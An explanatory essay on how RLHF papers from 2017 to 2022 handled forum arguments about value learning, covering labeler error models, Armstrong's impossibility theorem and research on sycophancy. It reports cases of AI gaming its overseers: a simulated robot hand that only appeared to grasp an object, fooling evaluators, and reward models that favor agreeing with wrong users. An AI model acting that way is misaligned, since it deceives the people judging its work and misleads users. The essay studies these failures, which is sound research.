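# How RLHF Papers from 2017 to 2022 Engaged with Forum Arguments about Value Learning

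## The forum arguments and the papers compared

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want from data about them, instead of having someone write the goal by hand. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method that applies a modest version of this idea. People compare samples of a system's behavior, and training makes the system more likely to behave in the ways they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method for modern neural networks from 2017 on. Anthropic adopted it after its founding in 2021, and by the end of 2022 it was a standard step in making a chatbot.

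Over roughly the same years, another group of writers argued about whether value learning could work at all, mostly without experiments, on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and on personal blogs. The two groups overlapped. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper from which most later RLHF work descends, also wrote two of the best-known blog essays on the limits of value learning. Ignorance of the forum arguments is therefore a poor general explanation for anything the papers leave out.

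### Value learning, ambitious and narrow

The idea of value learning predates the debate. LessWrong's topic page *Value Learning* credits it to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 argued against building a powerful agent by plain reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The reward is only a proxy for what the designers value, so an agent that pursues it can fail to achieve what they value. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed. A utility function assigns every outcome a number for how good it is. Most researchers kept writing reward functions themselves for some years. Anca Dragan, who led a lab at Berkeley, recalled in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that "we used to pretend that we'll just write down a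 reward function", before the field moved to learning one from human feedback.

Ambitious value learning means learning a full account of human values, good enough for a very capable AI to optimize without further correction. Rohin Shah, who edited the 2018 series described below, set out the idea in *What is ambitious value learning?* The system learns an explicit utility function from human behavior and then maximizes it, and the hope is that this makes the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Shah assumed unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated environment with false memories and watch what the person does. An objection that holds even under these assumptions applies to the idea itself, not just to the technology of 2018.

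Narrow value learning has been defined in two ways. Christiano used the term to mean learning the subgoals and preferences a system needs to help with a task. Shah, in *What is narrow value learning?*, used it to mean learning what people want in a limited domain, by any method that produces the wanted behavior, including plain imitation. When a reader pointed out the mismatch, Shah replied that it was deliberate and that both definitions referred to the same thing.

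In the same post, Shah classified nearly all existing work on preference learning as narrow. RLHF is preference learning, and the most serious objections in the series concern ambitious value learning, so RLHF researchers could fairly conclude that those objections did not apply to their work. That defense weakens as systems become more general. Shah ranked narrow methods by the breadth of situations they cover, from learning what food someone likes to learning a person's life goals, and remarked that the broadest of them come to resemble ambitious value learning. A program that plays one Atari game ranks near the bottom of this scale, and a chatbot that takes questions on any subject ranks well above it.

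Most of the forum writing used a different technique, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as its example. IRL infers a reward function from observed behavior, usually on the assumption that the behavior is close to optimal. The machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans illustrate it with an expert driver. An observer records the car's position and the driver's steering and braking, then looks for the reward function under which those actions make sense. The usual assumption allows for random mistakes, with better actions more likely than worse ones. This assumed link between what a person wants and what the person does is called the error model, and much of the forum debate is about it.

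### How RLHF works

An RLHF project begins with a system that can already produce some behavior, such as a simulated robot that flails about or a language model that writes passable summaries. Labelers paid by the laboratory compare two samples of the system's output and say which is better. They can often recognize good behavior without being able to produce it themselves, which Shah gave as the reason learning from preferences can exceed human performance and imitation can't.

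Next the researchers fit a reward model, a second network that takes in a sample of behavior and returns a score. They adjust it until the samples labelers preferred tend to score higher than the ones labelers rejected. The labelers may have judged only thousands of pairs, but the reward model can score any number of new samples with almost no extra work.

In the third step, the researchers use reinforcement learning to train the policy, the part of the system that chooses what to do or write, with the reward model's score as the reward. They may then send samples from the improved policy back to the labelers and repeat the process. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by DeepMind's Jan Leike and colleagues, divides the problem in the same way, into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and training a policy with that function.

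IRL starts from what people do and RLHF from what they say about samples. But choosing a sample is also human behavior, so RLHF also needs an assumption about how labelers' choices relate to what they want. Shah concluded more generally that any system that takes feedback from people must rest on some assumption about how to interpret it.

### The series of 2018 and 2019

According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, the Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, after a trial version in July, and replaced the older Agent Foundations Forum. Only members could post there, but the site copied everything to LessWrong (Shah, 2018, *Alignment Newsletter #31*). Shah's series on value learning began with a preface the day after the forum opened.

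Shah was then a graduate student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and wrote for both academic and forum readers. CHAI's news item *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) lists two posts about the same paper, one on the blog of Berkeley's AI researchers and another, with more background, on the Alignment Forum.

The series was meant to gather the best public writing on value learning in one place and connect it with a story. In a comment under the first post, Shah promised a case that ambitious value learning was hard and probably the wrong target, then added that posts by other people would make that case or a weaker one. When a reader asked for a bibliography, Shah answered that there wasn't really an outside body of research to list, because most of the first part was existing blog posts. An author in 2018 who wanted a respectable academic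 reference for these arguments would often have had trouble finding one.

The contents page of *Value Learning* lists eighteen posts in three chapters. The first chapter, on ambitious value learning, has six posts and ran from 1 to 11 November 2018. The second, on whether an advanced AI must maximize a utility function, has four posts and began on 1 December. The third, on narrow value learning and how people and AI systems might interact, began on 10 January 2019 and ended with Shah's conclusion on 3 February. The series quickly reached some people in academic machine learning. Ten days after it ended, a reading group at Cambridge University's engineering department met to discuss the first chapter, which Garriga Alonso (2019), in *Ambitious Value Learning*, introduced as an account of the "traditional" research agenda in AI safety.

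Shah wrote thirteen of the eighteen posts for the occasion. The other five were reposts:

- Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, from 2015. A copy on an explanatory website, Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, files it under Christiano's "AI control blog".
- Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also from 2015, which supplied the distinction on which the series rests.
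- Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, from early 2017.
- The post by Steinhardt and Evans on the same trouble in IRL, from a few weeks later.
- Stuart Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, which LessWrong dates to October 2017 in its earlier versions.

Four of these five make up the middle of the first chapter, with Shah's own posts on either side. The 2017 preferences paper first appeared in June of that year, so it could have cited Christiano's essays and both posts on mis-specified models, but not Armstrong's post, which came four months later, or the series, which began more than a year later. DeepMind's reward modeling paper is dated 19 November 2018, eight days after the first chapter ended and before the second began. The lack of a reference to the series as a whole therefore needs explaining only in papers from 2019 on.

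### The arguments

Eight arguments recur in this writing and bear on RLHF. Five come from the series, and the other three belong to a wider discussion that the series touches on or assumes.

| Argument | In one line | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic human error | People's mistakes follow patterns, so treating them as random noise leads to wrong conclusions about what people want. | Series, in reposts from 2015 and 2017 |
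| Unidentifiability | The same behavior fits many different reward functions, and more data doesn't settle which is right. | Series, in a repost from October 2017 |
| Ambitious against narrow goals | Learning to help with a task is a different and easier project than learning all that people value. | Series, in a repost from 2015 |
| Reward uncertainty | An AI that remains unsure of its reward has a reason to go on learning from people. | Series, new in January 2019, with older academic relatives |
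| Emptiness of "maximizes a utility function" | Any behavior at all maximizes some utility function, so the description predicts nothing. | Series, new in December 2018 |
| Over-optimization of a proxy | Under enough pressure an imperfect measure comes apart from the thing it measures. | Wider discussion, often as "Goodhart's law" |
| Tasks people cannot judge | People can't reward good work that they are unable to recognize. | Wider discussion, above all Christiano's blog |
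| Whose values count | People disagree, and somebody has to choose whose judgments train the system. | Wider discussion, with proposals going back to 2004 |

The first of these concerns systematic bias rather than carelessness. Asked on a podcast what "bias" meant in this setting, Shah gave the example of people who discount the future more steeply than is rational (AXRP, 2020). A tired labeler's errors average out over enough comparisons, but a labeler who always favors short-term benefits errs consistently, and a reward model will learn that bias along with everything else.

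The arguments apply to different parts of RLHF. Human error, unjudgeable tasks and the choice of whose values count all concern the comparisons. Unidentifiability concerns the fitting of the reward model, and over-optimization concerns the training of the policy. Reward uncertainty is a proposal for how the system should treat the reward model's scores. The remaining two arguments are about what sort of thing an AI is and how much one should ask it to learn. They have no fixed place in the procedure, and an engineer can complete all three steps without taking a position on either.

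### The papers

Fourteen papers carry most of the comparison. Four of them appeared in the period at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that went by the name NIPS until 2018:

- Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues (2017), *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, from OpenAI and DeepMind (NIPS 2017).
- Ibarz, Leike, Pohlen and colleagues (2018), *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, from DeepMind and OpenAI (NeurIPS 2018).
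- Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2020), *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, from OpenAI (NeurIPS 2020).
- Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, OpenAI's account of the models it called InstructGPT (NeurIPS 2022).

The other ten circulated in those years as preprints, papers that their authors put online without waiting for a journal or conference:

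- Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), *AI Safety via Debate*, from OpenAI.
- Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*, from OpenAI.
- *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, from DeepMind, in 2018.
- Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, from OpenAI.
- Wu, Ouyang, Ziegler and colleagues (2021), *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, from OpenAI.
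- Askell, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2021), *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, from Anthropic.
- Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, from Anthropic.
- Saunders, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, from OpenAI.
- Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, from OpenAI, which reached the ICML conference in 2023.
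- Bai, Kadavath, Kundu and colleagues (2022), *Constitutional AI*, from Anthropic.

Venue matters because NeurIPS limited the main text to eight or nine pages and sent it to reviewers who might never have heard of LessWrong. Preprints have no page limit or reviewers, so if conference pressure explained the missing citations, we would expect preprints to cite forum texts more freely. Authorship also matters, since Christiano coauthored seven of the fourteen papers.

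### Four fates of an argument

An argument from the forums can meet one of four fates in a paper. Christiano's point about systematic error will do to illustrate them.

The argument is *cited* if a paper refers to the forum text itself, here the 2015 essay. It is *carried* if the paper makes the point but credits an academic version, such as the 2015 papers in which Evans and coauthors showed that inference goes wrong when people depart from rationality in regular ways. It is *unsourced* if the paper warns that labelers make predictable mistakes but gives no reference for the warning. It is *absent* if the paper treats every mistake as random noise without further comment.

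In one sentence near its start, DeepMind's reward modeling paper credits a list of predecessors for their "taxonomies and problem definitions". Most of the works cited are academic papers and institute reports, but the list includes a 2017 work by Christiano alone, whose solo writing on alignment in those years appeared on a blog.

Reference lists are good evidence of what authors chose to acknowledge but weak evidence of what they had read. Christiano could draw on his own essay without citing it, and colleagues in the same office share ideas in conversations that bibliographies don't record. Researchers can also discover some ideas independently. Someone who watches a game-playing agent get a high score from the reward model while playing badly has discovered over-optimization, regardless of what had been posted about it.

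How researchers handled a problem, such as how they modeled labelers' errors or when they stopped training, is often better evidence of engagement than whether they cited a forum post. Researchers can cite a post as related work without changing their experiment, or change their method in response to an argument they never credit. When a paper doesn't address an argument at all, the argument may simply fall outside its subject. A paper about Atari games, for example, has little reason to discuss whose values should govern the outcome.

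## The 2017 preferences paper and systematic human error

Two years before the 2017 preferences paper, its first author, Christiano, wrote an essay on why learning from human behavior might fail in the most demanding uses. "The easy goal inference problem is still hard" imagines that an AI's designers have two things they could never have in practice, unlimited computing power and a lookup table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations. They must then find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, and still very tough even when the person is making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

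The table contains the person's mistakes along with everything else. A novice chess player's table would let one predict every lost queen, but nothing in it marks those losses as mistakes. A system that predicts people perfectly can therefore only imitate them perfectly. To do better than the person, it has to discard some of the person's behavior as error and keep the rest as evidence of what the person wants. The error model makes that division, which is why Christiano called it "the main affair" and not an afterthought.

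Researchers can't get the error model from ordinary machine learning, because they normally judge a model by how well it predicts. Two models can predict the same behavior equally well but differ on which parts of it count as mistakes. Armstrong later made this point into a theorem. Error models in 2015 mostly assumed random noise, either in the observations or in the person's choices. Christiano replied that people are not rational agents with noise added, and that describing how they fall short of rationality is probably no easier than describing human behavior completely. Cognitive science might not help either, since it could show that the question was never well defined.

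In the essay, Christiano still calls goal inference a particularly promising angle on AI safety and encourages people to build working systems. He also makes an exception for narrow domains, where people act more or less rationally and "a simple error model is approximately right". Driving from one place to another is such a domain, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't.

### Good predictions from a wrong model

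In an early 2017 essay, Steinhardt expressed a similar worry in statistical terms. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can reproduce the true pattern in the data. Steinhardt illustrated this with a straight line fitted to a curve. More data doesn't help, because the best line depends on which stretch of the curve the data came from and is wrong outside that stretch.

Misspecification does more harm when researchers want a quantity that nobody can observe, such as a shopper's utility. If people prefer cold drinks on warm days but the sales records leave out the temperature, a fitted model may attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature, or may represent shoppers as more erratic than they are. The model can still predict sales well on similar days, but Steinhardt warned that a variable in it is not the utility function just because researchers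 call it that.

In their joint post, Steinhardt and Evans tested this on a simulated procrastinator. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One inference model treated Alice as rational apart from random noise, and after six idle days it assigned a very high probability to her caring little about the task. When she finished on day nine, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it started. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a pull toward immediate comfort that makes people put off things they care about. That model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

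One reader objected, in a comment on Steinhardt's post, that an AI able to do science would notice a poor fit and try other models until one worked. That is a fair reply to the example of the line and the curve, but it doesn't address another case in the joint post, a smoker named Bob who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior correctly in a wide range of situations, so there is no poor fit to notice. People reject the theory anyway because they know something about addiction that they didn't learn from Bob's choices.

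### The method and results of the 2017 paper

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without letting them see the true score. Labelers watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. They could also declare a tie or answer that they couldn't tell. The authors linked these choices to the reward model's estimates with the following formula:

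P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the estimated rewards added up over each clip, and the predicted probability that a person prefers one clip depends only on the difference between them. Equal totals give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compares to the Elo ratings used to predict chess results. It is a version of an assumption that Christiano's essay had called very simple, that people choose at random with a bias toward the better option.

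To fit the reward model, the authors minimized this loss over all the labeled pairs:

loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(clip 2 preferred) ]

If the labeler chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are one half, and pairs the labeler couldn't compare were discarded. The loss is low when the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Fitting therefore selects the reward model that best predicts those choices, but according to the 2015 essay, predictive accuracy can't separate good judgments from bad ones.

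The method worked well with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robot tasks, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward using 700 human comparisons. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

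*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also describes teaching behaviors for which no reward function existed, using feedback from the authors themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adds that staff spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand and got a less elegant flip.

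Some of the best results came from labelers whose judgments departed systematically from the official score. In the driving game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it learns little from the game's score at first. Labelers tended to favor any progress toward passing a car, and the agent they trained did better than one trained by a standard algorithm on the real score. On a task with a four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues told labelers to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and human feedback produced better results than simulated feedback based on the true reward. A systematic departure from the stated reward can thus be useful if it happens to favor what the designers want.

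### Random errors and shared errors

The basic formula makes a wrong answer almost impossible when one clip is far better than the other. Real labelers slip at a roughly constant rate, however easy the comparison. The authors therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers uniformly at random:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9 × (the probability from the formula above) + 0.05

Apart from the noise already built into the formula, the paper's only model of human error is the assumption that labelers answer at random 10% of the time. The paper tests the effect of removing or changing six parts of the method, but this assumption isn't among them. It comes closest to the forum debate in a footnote, which says that the formula treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that inferring the labeler's discount function would also be reasonable. Discounting was the bias that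 Steinhardt and Evans had built into Alice, though it can hardly matter much in a two-second clip.

Suppose clip B is better, but clip A looks better, and labelers choose A 70% of the time. To match their choices, the fitted formula must satisfy 0.9 × p + 0.05 = 0.70, which gives p = 0.722. The reward difference is then ln(0.722 / 0.278), or about 0.96, in favor of the worse clip. Without the 10% correction, it would be ln(0.70 / 0.30), or about 0.85. The correction makes the error slightly larger because it treats the same number of votes on each side as slips, which removes a larger share of the correct minority's votes.

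When labelers make a systematic error, more labels only make the wrong estimate more precise. If clip A misleadingly looks better than clip B, and labelers favor A in 70 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reward runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. With 10,000 comparisons in the same proportion, it runs from 0.91 to 1.01. In practice the reward model also learns from comparisons of other clips, which may offset the mistake if labelers judge those correctly, but not if the feature that makes A look better fools people wherever it appears.

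Random error, by contrast, leaves the ranking intact even when the assumed error rate is badly wrong, because random answers push the vote toward an even split but never past it. Suppose B is better by a reward of 1 and the labelers are unbiased, but 40% of their answers are random. They then choose B about 64% of the time. A reward model that allows for only 10% random answers would estimate B's lead at about 0.64, which is too small but still puts B ahead.

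The method Christiano and colleagues used to pick clips for labeling also did not guard against shared errors. They usually trained three reward models on different samples of the labels and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. If the labelers share a bias, all three models learn it and agree, so the procedure has no basis for returning to the pairs that most need rechecking.

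### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's announcement, though not the paper, describes a shared error of this kind. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and training reinforced the behavior.

A hundred more evaluators watching from the same camera would probably have made the same mistake, and the 10% allowance for random answers would not have corrected it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth, and left the error model unchanged. Before they could make this fix, they had to know that the hand wasn't holding anything, which they could not have learned from the comparisons.

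OpenAI also wrote more generally in the announcement that the algorithm does only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, and that in some domains agents may learn to trick the people judging them. Both points are unsourced, and the argument about systematic error is absent from the paper, apart from a remark that human error in labeling may explain some weak Atari results.

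### Who the paper cited

The paper does engage with the broader concern about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. Christiano and colleagues connect this concern to their warning that a simple reward function often produces behavior that satisfies the function but not the people who wrote it. They cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a *Scientific American* article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Christiano and Steinhardt both coauthored the preprint, so the paper cites two of the forum debate's main writers, but for their academic work.

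"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its method as a special case of cooperative IRL, a 2016 framework in which a human and a robot play a game together to maximize the human's reward. In the paper's version, the human can only state preferences. The paper cites no forum writing. It also doesn't cite the academic papers by Evans and coauthors on inferring preferences from biased choices, which would have been an easy way to bring in the forum argument about systematic human error.

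The authors must have known about the problem of systematic human error. Christiano had written the 2015 essay. Steinhardt and Evans credited a post on Christiano's blog with many similar points about misspecification and thanked him for commenting on sections of their own post. A few months later, Evans read a draft of the preferences paper and is named in its acknowledgments.

Lack of space does little to explain why the paper doesn't cite the forum texts, since the longer preprint doesn't cite them either. Christiano and colleagues did lose some references to the page limit when they cut the passage on cooperative IRL and much of the discussion of earlier work from the NIPS proceedings version.

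The choice of tasks better explains the paper's simple error model. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" presents a method for teaching behavior that people can recognize but not demonstrate, and its experiments used goals that are easy to recognize. The instructions to labelers left little room for interpretation. For one robot, labelers were to judge first how well its center moved to the right and to use height only as a tiebreaker. Labelers of Atari clips first had to play the game themselves for five minutes. Most of the tasks also had a true score to check results against, so a harmful bias would have shown up as poor performance. Christiano's essay had accepted a simple error model for narrow domains like these, so the paper is consistent with the essay.

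Christiano also regarded narrow value learning as separate from ambitious value learning, so an objection to the ambitious kind has little bearing on a robot that learns to flip. For tasks that people can't judge, he was working on amplification, an idea for improving their judgment with AI assistance.

These two explanations account for the experiments better than for how the experiments were presented. The paper's discussion ends with the prospect of powerful systems working "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". In its announcement, DeepMind (2017) warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behavior, and OpenAI presented the work as a step toward safe AI. Complex human values lie outside the domains in which Christiano trusted a simple error model, and the discussion could easily have included a sentence saying so.

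### Later research on labeler bias

Academic work soon supported part of the forum argument. *Human irrationality* and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* both examined reward inference under wrong assumptions about people. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumed random noise around good choices. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made the person's goals easier to infer. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small reward nearby without seeing a larger one farther away. A system that assumes only random noise would infer that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

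The mathematical results are more mixed. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an assumed model of human behavior can be very close to the true one and still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also proves that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, under mild conditions on how people behave. Simulations with several biases agreed with this second result. A designer may therefore be able to use an imperfect error model, provided it is close to the truth and people's behavior meets those conditions.

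The clearest recent analysis of biased comparisons concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) assumed unlimited preference data, much as Christiano had assumed unlimited data on behavior. They averaged the log-odds that labelers choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one across pairs of answers. If the formula describes labelers' choices exactly, the fitted reward favors agreement on average whenever this mean is positive. For the two clips above, the log-odds are 0.85, the value obtained without the 10% correction.

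Training then amplifies the bias. In the form of RLHF that became standard for language models, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward. If the original policy gives two answers equally often and the worse one has a reward 0.96 higher, the ideal policy gives the worse answer about 72% of the time at β = 1 and about 99% at β = 5, so a moderate majority among labelers becomes near-uniform behavior in the system.

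Shapira and colleagues also measured the effect in publicly available reward models. They wrote prompts in which a user hints at or insists on a wrong answer, and for each prompt generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several replies, increasing the number of replies made sycophancy more common on the first group of prompts and less common on the second. The experiment did not test the people who trained the reward models, but Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, with truthfulness held equal, people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs.

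Reward models can also make a bias worse than it was in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models of human preference on answers that differed in a single superficial feature, and the models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper traces the problem to patterns in the training data that standard RLHF can magnify, so better labelers would not fully solve it.

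*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined how consistently people score material from 0 to 100 in two public datasets. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to an equivalent request in different words. In one dataset, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

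Random noise around a shared opinion would not produce such a one-sided gap. But part of the gap may come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also doesn't establish that the consistent raters are right about what is harmful. Even errors that seem random may be shared. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift many labelers' judgments in the same direction at once, and proposes ways to check for this.

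Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the standard assumptions are reasonable when one answer is clearly better and everyone understands the question the same way. Most of the 2017 robot tasks fit that description, but the judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support that chatbot developers now ask labelers to make often don't. In response to the suggestion that a richer statistical model of noise could handle the problem, they argue that the model's designer must still decide which answers express a preference. Christiano described a similar difficulty in 2015. They leave open whether their method of filtering raters leads to better reward models.

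## The proof that behavior does not reveal preferences

In 2015 Christiano wrote that separating what people want from the mistakes they make was a wide open problem. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in an October 2017 forum post that observation alone can never solve it. A colleague, Sören Mindermann, helped turn the argument into a paper that appeared at NeurIPS in 2018. After that, RLHF authors could cite a conference paper when they mentioned the problem.

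The post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* opens with a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider flips the switch back. The machine might want to press the first button, and the switch overrides it. It might want to press the second, and the switch lets it. Or the switch might change what it wants. All three descriptions fit everything the machine will ever do. One reader asked what a retractable pen wants, and suggested that the idea of preferences doesn't apply to such objects. The reply was that many human values are like the machine, because they shift with influences that may or may not be relevant to them.

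### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, the first version of the paper, describe a person as a pair. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into behavior, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The resulting policy π specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if

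p(R) = π

An observer can see only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, much as Christiano had assumed a complete table of a person's behavior.

The basic theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. This planner is compatible with every reward function, so even perfect knowledge of someone's behavior doesn't rule out any of them.

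Suppose a labeler reads two summaries of a news story, A and B, and chooses B. At least three kinds of labeler would do this:

| Labeler | Rule for choosing | Reward for A | Reward for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, likes B | Take the higher reward | 0 | 1 | B |
| Anti-rational, dislikes B | Take the lower reward | 0 | −1 | B |
| No preferences | Take B regardless | 0 | 0 | B |

These are small versions of three "degenerate" pairs that fit any behavior. The first combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The second reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward. The third combines the planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero everywhere.

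Other compatible pairs are easier to believe than an anti-rational labeler. A labeler who wants accuracy may choose B over the more accurate A because B is longer and looks more thorough. Sensible behavior can even be compatible with two exactly opposite reward functions. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice calls Bob's bet with a very strong poker hand, which he can beat only if he holds two particular cards. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he holds those cards.

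Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum, where regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the AI's policy earns. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and an AI must give the labeler one of the two summaries. If it gives B and the true rewards are 1 for A and −1 for B, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it gives A, it risks the same regret should the rewards be reversed. An AI that flips a coin can't have an expected regret above 1, because its expected reward is halfway between the rewards for the two summaries. Since every reward function is compatible with what the labeler did, no method of learning from the labeler's behavior can guarantee a lower regret than the coin flip.

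### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

The paper's most distinctive contribution is an argument that a preference for simplicity won't help, although Armstrong had initially hoped it would. Such a preference is the usual answer to impossibility results of this kind. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists manage by preferring simple ones. By the same reasoning, the theory that a labeler is anti-rational might be rejected as needlessly complicated.

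The argument measures the complexity of something by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for everything a person would do is very long. Any compatible pair has to reproduce that behavior, so the pair's program can't be much shorter. A degenerate pair needs the same program plus a few lines. For the planner that ignores its input, those lines output the policy whatever the reward. For the greedy planner, they assign a reward of 1 to any action that matches the policy and pick the action with the highest reward. The reversed pair needs the greedy pair's lines plus two minus signs. The three degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any explanation of the behavior can be, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages in which the extra lines are short.

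The final version of the paper only conjectures that the true explanation is longer, and supports this with an informal argument. A reasonable account of a person includes how far each action falls short of the best one available, which is in effect a map of the person's biases. The degenerate pairs contain no such map, because in each of them the person always succeeds completely, always fails completely or has nothing at stake. If the map takes a lot of code even given the policy, the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, and a preference for simplicity favors the wrong answer. The 2017 version has a theorem to this effect, but it assumes that the map is complex. That assumption would be false if a short program could compute people's irrationality from their behavior.

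One damaging result doesn't depend on the conjecture. The true pair and its exact reversal have nearly the same length, because two minus signs turn one into the other. Under a strict rule that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, a ten-bit difference would still change the probability by a factor of about a thousand. But which version is longer depends on the programming language, and a language built around minimizing cost functions might make the reversal shorter.

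Shah was more cautious about what this means in practice. In a note at the top of the 2018 repost of Armstrong's essay, he wrote that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to regularization, the techniques that push neural networks toward simpler solutions. He still thought the argument suggestive, but warned that machine learning researchers might find its theoretical perspective alien.

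### From the posts to the paper

Armstrong developed much of the paper in public. The LessWrong copy of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* lists later posts that link to it, including three published within four weeks of the original. They cover detecting when an AI has overridden someone's values, regret as evidence of what people want, and why Kolmogorov complexity makes the problem worse. All three subjects have sections in the 19 December 2017 version of the paper. The poker example also draws on a forum post from June 2018.

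The paper added the theorem about the harm wrong guesses can do and a comparison with earlier work. IRL researchers already knew that several reward functions can fit the same behavior. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best, and observing a person in only a few environments leaves many rewards undetermined. Observing people in more environments can solve the second problem, but it doesn't necessarily help when nobody knows how irrational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann also connect their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be.

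The paper drops the post's opening line, "Humans have no values", and its machine with buttons. The post concluded that IRL seems bound to fail, whereas the paper concludes that IRL can't succeed without assumptions of a particular kind.

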